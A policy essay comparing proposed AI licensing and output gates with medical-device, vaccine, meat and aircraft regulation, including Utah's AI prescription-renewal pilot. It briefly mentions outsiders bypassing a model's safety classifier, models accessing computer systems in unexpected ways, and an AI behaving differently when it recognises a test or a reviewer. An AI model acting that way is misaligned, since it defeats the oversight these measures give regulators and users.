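The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and again before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Developers released Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within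 three weeks of each other, so several generations of models could appear before the main rules applied.

The burden of proof matters most when tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, as happened with several models in 2025. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could withhold approval from such a model until the developer produced better evidence. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and uncertainty might not meet that standard.

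Fable 5 also shows the limits of approving a model before release. Anthropic had worked with government testers on its models for nearly two years, yet outsiders found a bypass within three days of the launch. A regulator that licensed the model on 9 June would have needed a way to respond quickly on 12 June. Emergency powers alone, with no approval before release, let a government act only after somebody has noticed the danger.

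### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposals

In September, Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, citing Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet agreed on how much power the government would have or who would test the models, and they had not published a draft.

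By the end of that month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Overriding state law would have removed some existing duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three newer federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

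On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

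A court hearing would provide much of what the Cato Institute found missing in June, including public reasons and a chance to reply. It would also be slower than an export order, and the government would have to prove a danger that current tests often cannot measure. A judge who saw the Amazon report and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models might well have let Fable 5 stay on the market.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait differs from a licence because it would apply however well the model did in tests. It would give evaluators time to find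 problems before a faulty model could influence its successors. Amodei opposes a general pause.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

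On 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

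The accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to block a model or an action. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board, which decides what to do. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The commitment covers in-house models because its monitoring applies during training. Its controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These controls address what went wrong in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. But a company could meet the commitment without a gate, using monitoring that discovers an intrusion afterwards, as OpenAI's review did in August.

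### China

China requires providers to get approval before launch and to keep controlling outputs afterwards. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. After launch, the provider is responsible for the content. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

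A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out how to do the assessment since November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, known as TC260-003, which introduced numerical pass marks:

| What the tester examines | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
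| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The list contains 31 risks, from subversion of state power and other breaches of "core socialist values" to discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and check what users type. If a user enters illegal content three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider is supposed to act, for example by suspending that user's service.

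The last two rows of the table limit both kinds of error a gate can make. A service fails if it answers more than 5 per cent of the forbidden questions or refuses more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. The permitted questions cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so that a provider can't pass by refusing to discuss them at all. American licensing proposals rarely limit false alarms, although Fable 5's users had to accept more of them as a condition of the model's return.

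These samples are fairly small. A service that would refuse only 93 per cent of all the questions it should refuse would still reach the 95 per cent mark in about one in ten random samples of 300. A provider that could draw a new sample after each failure would probably pass before long. The questions also come from a prepared bank, so the results reveal little about whether a user could get a request past the filter by repeatedly rephrasing it.

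China's rules don't cover some of the dangers that most worry American legislators. The Interim Measures don't apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. The assessment mainly covers what a chatbot says, but an agent can do harm without producing any forbidden text. Anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets it without the provider's keyword filter, though the model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to.

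The Chinese system is nevertheless evidence that a government can run both checks on a large scale. What gets blocked depends heavily on who writes the rules. The same filters that block instructions for fraud also block political criticism, and a provider that can be penalized for failing to block prohibited content has good reason to refuse more than the law requires.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates most AI according to its use. Systems used for tasks such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control count as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and in most cases registers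 the system in an EU database.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, whereas licensing would require a regulator's approval. For biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, the provider must use an independent body if it has not fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise, it can choose between that body and self-assessment. AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure.

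In the EU, a substantially modified AI system needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning after sale. This rule partly settles when a changed model is a new one, but it works best for foreseeable changes, and many of the ways customers extend a general-purpose model can't be foreseen.

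Article 14(5) adds a check on individual outputs. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance by comparing them with a database. If a stadium camera matches a spectator to a list of banned fans, the staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The law therefore requires a human gate and makes the organisation using the system responsible for operating it.

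A second reviewer helps only if both reviewers look carefully and make different mistakes. In Anthropic's study of coding approvals, testers let through about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. If two stadium reviewers were equally inattentive and their errors were independent, both would approve a wrong match about 75 per cent of the time (0.864² ≈ 0.75). Comparing two faces is very different from reading computer commands, so the real rate could be far lower. But the calculation suggests that adding a second reviewer doesn't make up for giving the first too little time or too many cases.

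EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom. The Act also bans police from identifying people in public in real time except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and each permitted use needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can begin first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. The authorisation covers an operation, which may produce many matches.

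Most of these requirements are not yet in force. The high-risk rules, including Article 14(5), were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The restrictions on real-time identification by police have applied since February 2025.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to release it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer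 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has a legal power to do what the United States did to Fable 5 with export controls, and a developer can challenge the use of that power in court.

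## What do medical devices show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the closest thing to a working licensing system for AI. It has reviewed medical devices before sale since 1976, and AI software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. About three-quarters work with medical images, for example by marking possible tumours on a scan.

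### Routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products and includes most AI software. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers.

| Route | Used for | What the maker must show | FDA's target | Standard fee, year to September 2026 |
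|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | The device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | 90 days | $26,067 |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Rules for this kind of device can keep it reasonably safe and effective | 150 days | $173,782 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The device itself is reasonably safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel | $579,272 |

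The FDA stops the clock while it waits for a maker to answer questions, so a review often takes longer than its target.

About 97 per cent of AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its product with a "predicate", a device already legally on sale that has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the product performs as well. Laboratory tests are often enough. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device, in a chain going back to products sold before 1976.

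De Novo is for a device that has no predicate but isn't dangerous enough to need full approval. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorize IDx-DR, based on a trial with 900 patients. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. A De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later devices, and a competing eye-screening system, EyeArt, gained 510(k) clearance in 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR.

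### Recalls

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 for faults that could have caused serious injury or death. Of these, 80 (71 per cent) involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route and 21 (19 per cent) involved devices that had premarket approval. Far more devices take the 510(k) route, so its larger share of recalls does not by itself show that its devices are less safe.

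*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021) reports that makers had recalled about 11 per cent of some 28,000 devices with 510(k) clearance, and about 27 per cent of some 300 with premarket approval. The FDA reserves premarket approval, the stricter review, for products like heart valves, where a small fault can kill, so the higher recall rate doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices worse. Neither study can show how many recalls a stricter review of the 510(k) devices would have prevented.

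*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It links 60 of them (6 per cent) to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common where the maker had reported no clinical validation. The 6 per cent is lower than the rate for 510(k) devices in general, but many of the AI devices were new and had had little time to fail.

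AI medical devices often lack validation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them and stated that they had not done one for 218. So FDA authorisation often means that a product resembles an earlier one, a much weaker finding than *Certified Safe* would require of a frontier model. An AI licensing law that allowed approval by resemblance would probably produce similar gaps, because developers could point to a predecessor for each new model.

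### A product that changes after approval

Under the ordinary rules, a device maker needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That suits a hip implant, which might change every few years. But AI software can improve whenever its maker collects more data, and requiring a new review each time would discourage updates.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker sets out future changes in advance. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. According to its guidance for AI software, a plan has three parts:

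- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and how users will learn of an update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

If a change is in the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The maker keeps a record that inspectors can examine.

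A hypothetical program flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The plan lets the maker retrain it on new X-rays. The maker sets aside 2,000 images for testing, 400 with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without, and never uses them in training. The current version finds 368 of the 400 collapsed lungs (92 per cent) and wrongly flags 128 of the 1,600 other images (8 per cent). Under the plan, a new version must do at least as well on both measures and find at least 88 per cent of the collapsed lungs on images from each type of X-ray machine.

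The retrained version finds 380 of the 400 (95 per cent) and wrongly flags 112 (7 per cent), so it is better overall. But it finds only 84 of the 100 images that came from portable machines, so the maker can't release it. After further work it finds 90 of those 100 and the other results hold, so the maker can release the update the same week.

The maker would still need a new review to use the software on children, to have it diagnose patients instead of ordering a queue, or to make it look for tumours, because those changes alter what the device is for. A change to the plan itself, such as a lower pass mark, generally needs a review too. The test images also need protection from repeated use, because a maker that retrained the software 50 times and tried every version on the same 2,000 images might eventually pass by luck.

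This handles changing models better than reviewing every update or reviewing none. A government could use it for gates as well. After June 2026, for example, Anthropic could have agreed in advance how many attacks and harmless requests each new version of Fable 5's classifier had to handle correctly. But a plan, like the EU's exemption for planned changes, covers only what the maker can foresee.

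### Generative AI and intended use

Every step of medical device review depends on the device's intended use, which determines the risk class, the tests and the choice of predicate (the already marketed device used for comparison). A chatbot built on a language model can answer almost any question, including questions outside the intended use on its label.

The FDA took this problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, when the committee first met in November 2024. Members discussed what evidence the agency should ask for before sale and how to monitor such products afterwards. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered mental health chatbots. The FDA described a hypothetical prescription product for treating adults with depression, then asked how the risks would change if it were available without a prescription or treated children. The agency had not yet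 authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

Some software avoids FDA review because a person checks its output. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises health professionals is not a device if they can independently review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for this exemption. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It had treated a program that gave a single recommendation as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules where only one option makes clinical sense. The clinician's check in effect replaces advance approval, which works only if clinicians actually check. Anthropic's study of coding approvals gives some reason to doubt that busy people will.

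### The terms of Utah's pilot

The exemption doesn't cover software that deals directly with patients, as Doctronic's prescription agent has done in Utah since January 2026. State and federal laws also restrict prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

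A patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the label with records in the Surescripts prescription network. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. If the system finds no problem, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

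The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets the review schedule for the pilot's three phases. Physicians check every renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients and after it is issued for the next 1,000, then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state can end it at any time for any reason.

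Press reports describe a stricter rule than the signed agreement does. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 checks before the system worked alone in all of them. Under the signed terms, 250 patients cover the whole list, or about 1.3 per drug, so many drugs could reach the second phase without a physician having checked a single renewal of them.

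Even a perfect record over 250 cases would be limited evidence. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − p)^250, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1.2 per cent. So a first phase with no serious errors could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system makes about 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. If each class had 250 cases, the same limit would at least apply to each class separately.

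The state has more discretion than these numbers suggest. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical licensing board in April that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second begins. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. China's test for chatbots, by contrast, specifies the score a provider needs.

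The board had asked the state to suspend the pilot, and said it had learned of the agreement only after the parties made it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The department refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. This review therefore let the state continue an experiment whose safety it could not yet establish, which a regulator that could only grant or refuse a licence could not have done.

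### What the physicians found

Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes as coming from a small sample. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to look agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 28 per cent the AI passed the case to a physician, who considered this appropriate 69 per cent of the time and overcautious the rest. For every 1,000 cases, this works out as follows:

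| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case on | 193 | 87 |

Physicians thought that 258 of the 1,000 cases needed more attention before renewal. The AI would have renewed 65 of these (25 per cent) and held back 87 of the 742 that the physicians would have renewed (12 per cent). In the 65 cases, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and the patient might have been safe, so the 25 per cent is not a rate of injury.

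Doctronic publicises a higher figure, 97 per cent agreement. For this figure, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and the company counted a case as agreement if either physician agreed with the AI. Nobody re-reviewed the renewals that the first physician had approved, so this procedure could only raise the score. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to the medical board, makes a fairer defence by reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

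Reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require regular blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues pointed out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). A physician who works from the same incomplete record may miss the same problem and therefore agree with the AI.

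Later figures are less favourable. Nonalgorithmic recounts that journalists obtained data showing the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72 per cent in the early results, so the two figures probably measure different things. The 2,317 requests may include those from people who gave up or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2 per cent of its completed renewals.

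Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had also heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the reported disagreements between its system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefits patients. Ten volunteer clinicians have since begun checking the company's data for the state.

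### From checked outputs to a licence

Seven months after launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, and Doctronic was already planning changes. Adam Oskowitz, its co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. The company also hopes to add drugs to the list. Each adjustment makes the earlier evidence less relevant. A less cautious system would hold back fewer good renewals than the 87 in the figures above, but it might let through more doubtful ones than the 65.

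In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello describes a related danger she calls "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. Doctronic needs the state's written consent to change its proposal, and it may not renew drugs outside the list. But the agreement also provides for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and it doesn't specify how much retraining would send the system back to the first phase. The state could fill this gap with a change control plan that requires each new version to repeat the earlier cases and meet fixed limits on both kinds of error before it replaces the old one.

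Utah is considering a more permanent arrangement that resembles the training of doctors. Under one model in the State of Utah's presentation, the FDA would evaluate an AI, which would then serve a "digital residency" monitored by the state. The state's licensing division would provide continuing enforcement. Checks on individual outputs during the residency would provide the evidence for a licence. This evidence has an advantage over laboratory tests because the patients are real and the AI is doing its actual job. A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test would have fewer chances to do so, although it might still detect whether a physician was reviewing its work.

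The state is also widening the range of tasks. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state treats this pilot as separate from Doctronic's, whose record with renewals is little help in judging whether another system can diagnose a skin condition.

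### A stated use

The same approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Reviewers in Utah could decide whether a renewal was right because they knew what the system was for. Doctronic also offers a general health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million conversations by the time the company applied to the state. The agreement excludes the chatbot, so 250 good renewals don't count toward approving it. A frontier model writes software, gives medical advice and controls other programs, often for the same user, so a regulator couldn't say which 250 outputs would be a fair sample.

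A residency also assumes that early mistakes are tolerable. If the physician misses an unsuitable renewal, one patient may suffer, and the state can stop the pilot before many more do. This assumption doesn't hold for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because a single mistake during the trial could cause the disaster the trial was meant to prevent.

Device regulation therefore transfers best to applications that developers build on a general model, as the AI Now Institute concluded. The regulator still needs to know when the underlying model changes. If a supplier replaces the language model behind a medical tool, the tool may behave differently with patients even though its name, label and intended use stay the same. The tool's maker could promise in a change control plan to test each new version before using it, but it can keep that promise only if the supplier gives notice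 and keeps the old version running until testing is finished.

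## What do vaccines, meat and aircraft show?

Regulators approve the design or process behind vaccines, meat and aircraft, and they also check individual units or batches because one vaccine batch, carcass or aircraft differs from the next. They have relaxed some of these checks over time. The FDA has little reason to check each copy of an approved AI device, since every copy runs the same code.

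### Vaccines

A vaccine needs a licence, which depends on clinical trials. The trials of COVID-19 vaccines had 30,000 to 40,000 participants, according to *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* (Milne, Wagner and colleagues, 2023). In the US and most EU countries, each batch of a licensed vaccine may also need an official release before the maker can sell it.

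The reason is that biological products vary. *National control laboratory independent lot testing of COVID-19 vaccines* (Rose, Stickings and colleagues, 2021) traces the variation to the product itself, the manufacturing process and the tests, which often use living cells. A factory can follow the same recipe twice and get a weaker batch the second time. Since one batch can contain hundreds of thousands of doses, a weak one could leave many people unprotected.

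In the United States, 21 CFR 610.2, *Requests for samples and protocols; official release*, lets the FDA demand samples and test results from any batch of a licensed biological product and forbid sale until the agency releases the batch. The agency may impose that wait only when the product's safety, purity or potency requires it. Article 114 of the EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) gives member states a similar power over several groups of vaccines, including those for infants and public immunisation programmes. If one state has examined a batch and found that it meets the specifications, the others may not require a second examination.

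The official laboratory's tests can show that a batch of vaccine matches the licensed product. For an mRNA vaccine, European laboratories check the appearance, the identity (whether it is the right vaccine), the potency and whether the RNA is intact. They also review the maker's results. The official laboratory doesn't repeat all of the maker's tests, or the clinical trials, which are the only way to show that the product protects people.

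EU law gives the laboratories 60 days for this. They normally finish one to seven working days after receiving the maker's full results, because they test their samples while the maker is still testing its own. The FDA has no deadline but aims for 30 business days, according to its *Lot Release*.

Between December 2020 and July 2022, European laboratories checked more than 2,750 batches of COVID-19 vaccine and rejected a small number. In one early batch, some vials fell below the potency limit and others passed. Regulators rejected part of the batch, and the maker improved its own testing. Milne and colleagues, who work for the laboratories and the body that coordinates them, don't say exactly how many batches failed, so it is hard to judge how much harm the system prevented. They also note that a laboratory mistake can make a good batch fail, like a false alarm from a gate.

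The FDA excuses some products from these checks. Under its *Guidance on Alternatives to Lot Release for Licensed Biological Products* (1993), a maker applies by submitting records of every batch it has made, including rejected ones, and of complaints, recalls and major process changes. A couple of hundred batches without problems could be enough history, according to *CBER's Lot Release System*, a presentation from the agency's biologics centre. Like 250 clean renewals in Utah, that number alone is fairly weak evidence, because about 1.5 per cent of batches could still be faulty. So the agency also wants evidence that the maker has its process and factory under control.

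A product that qualifies goes on "surveillance", which means the maker still sends samples from time to time but no longer has to wait for permission to sell. In 1995 the FDA went further and exempted whole classes of well-understood products, such as monoclonal antibodies. It can reverse an exemption, as it did for a couple of years when one maker had trouble controlling the moisture in its product. A major change to the manufacturing process can also bring the checks back. Utah's pilot similarly moves from full checks to samples, but it has no rule for bringing full checks back after a major change to the AI.

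### Meat

The U.S. Code's *Post mortem examination of carcasses and marking or labeling* requires government inspectors to examine carcasses after slaughter, and a separate law requires the same for "each bird processed". Inspectors can see tumours, abscesses and dirt, but not *Salmonella* or dangerous strains of *E. coli*, which healthy-looking carcasses can carry. A laboratory can detect these bacteria by growing them from a sample, but that takes a day or more, and a fast line handles over 8,000 chickens an hour. In 1993, an outbreak of *E. coli* from undercooked hamburgers killed four children in the western United States, although the beef had passed inspection.

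In 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, responded to this kind of hazard with a rule based on Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a plant works out where contamination could occur and which steps can control it. It sets a limit for each of those steps, monitors whether the limit is met, and plans what to do if something goes wrong. For example, a plant might set a maximum temperature for chilled birds, measure it throughout the day and hold back any birds that get too warm. Government inspectors check that the system works.

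FSIS sets different standards for hazards that inspectors can and can't see. It allows no visible faeces on a chicken carcass entering the chiller. For *Salmonella*, it allows up to 9.8 per cent of sampled carcasses to test positive over 52 weeks, according to its *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026).

Carcass inspection continued after 1996 because the law still required it, but FSIS moved part of the work to the plants' own staff. Government inspectors used to stand along the line, find the defects and tell employees what to trim. Since 2014, chicken plants have been able to choose a system in which employees sort and trim the birds first, and a government inspector looks at each one at the end of the line. At the normal limit of 140 birds a minute, the inspector has about 0.43 seconds per bird, compared with about 1.7 seconds under an older system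 that allows 35 birds a minute for each inspector.

In February 2026, FSIS proposed raising the chicken limit to 175 a minute, which would leave 0.34 seconds per bird. It also proposed removing the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour at plants that use a similar system for pork. FSIS had tried to remove the pork limit in 2019, and a union sued over the faster lines and the smaller number of government inspectors. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), a court restored the limit in 2021 because the agency had ignored comments about workers' safety. The court left the rest of the system in place.

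The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* argues that the 2026 proposals would encourage investment and make food cheaper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Livable Future's *Comment Letters on the USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service's proposal* (2026) oppose the proposals as a danger to workers and food safety.

FSIS relies partly on a study it commissioned, which covered 97 chicken plants from July 2018 to July 2019. Some had waivers that let them run faster than 140 birds a minute. Neither *Salmonella* nor violations of the rules on food safety and process control were significantly more common at the plants with waivers.

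This is reasonable evidence that well-run plants can go faster. But only plants with a good record on *Salmonella* and a year of compliance with the rules could get a new waiver, and several of the faster plants stayed below 160 birds a minute. The result may not hold for an average plant running at 175. The study also can't be used to judge whether having fewer government inspectors is safe, because all 97 plants already used the newer system.

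### Aircraft

An airliner needs approval at four levels before it takes off with passengers.

| Approval | What it covers | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | A wing too weak for the loads it will meet |
| Production certificate | The factory | A faulty tool that leaves hidden bolts loose |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | A missing part |
| Clearance for a flight | One aircraft on one day | Ice on the wings |

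Some questions about an aircraft can be answered only by evaluating its design. To show that a wing is strong enough, the maker may load a test wing to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. That can ruin the wing, so nobody does it to every aircraft. Checking that each aircraft matches the approved design also won't reveal a flaw in the design itself, such as the one that contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

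The production certificate covers the factory's quality controls, which matter because many faults are hidden once the aircraft is assembled. The airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. It normally has no expiry date, but it stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft properly.

Like the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration can tighten its checks on units when it loses confidence in a factory. In 2022, after production faults in Boeing's 787, the agency stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new 787s and issued them itself. In September 2025 it agreed to let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks.

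For each US airline flight, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for deciding whether it can go safely. That decision depends on things no certificate can show, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel for that day's weather.

For AI, a model licence corresponds to the type certificate, and supervision of the developer corresponds roughly to the production certificate. A check on each customer's installation would be the closest match to an airworthiness certificate. A computer can easily confirm that a copy of a model is identical to the approved one by comparing their cryptographic fingerprints. But two hospitals can give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions, and one of them may make a dangerous mistake. An output gate is closest to a flight clearance, because it can use facts that nobody had when the model or the installation was approved.

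### When checking units adds something

Checking every unit is worthwhile, roughly, if

p × d × H > c

Here p is the share of units that are harmful, d is the share of harmful units that the check catches, H is the average harm from a harmful unit, and c is the cost of checking one unit, including false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 prescription renewals, 2 per cent were harmful and the gate caught 80 per cent of those. Since 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, the gate would be worth having if each check cost less than 1.6 per cent of the average harm from a harmful renewal.

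The formula assumes that units vary. If they were all identical, testing one thoroughly would be enough. A model's outputs vary far more than any factory's products. A vaccine factory is meant to make the same product every time, whereas a model is meant to produce something different for each request. Even the same request can get different answers, because models usually generate words partly at random.

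Sampling works much less well for AI outputs than for vaccines. A laboratory can judge a vaccine batch from a few vials because every vial should contain the same mixture, but twenty good answers about cooking don't show how a model will answer a question about nerve gas. An attacker can also keep rewording a request until the model gives a harmful answer. The gate therefore has to check every output where a single bad one could do great damage. It can read an output without using it up, whereas a laboratory has to open each vial it tests.

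The check must also be able to find the defect in a single unit. A gate with the patient's record can spot a prescription for the wrong dose, much as a meat inspector can spot a tumour on a carcass. Other faults are more like *Salmonella*, which the inspector can't see. Suppose a recruitment model rejects 40 per cent of women and 30 per cent of equally qualified men. Each rejection may come with a plausible reason, so a gate that reads them one at a time could pass them all and miss the bias, which shows up only in the rates. A HACCP-style approach would be to set a limit on the difference in rates, measure it regularly, and correct the model or its training data when the difference exceeds the limit.

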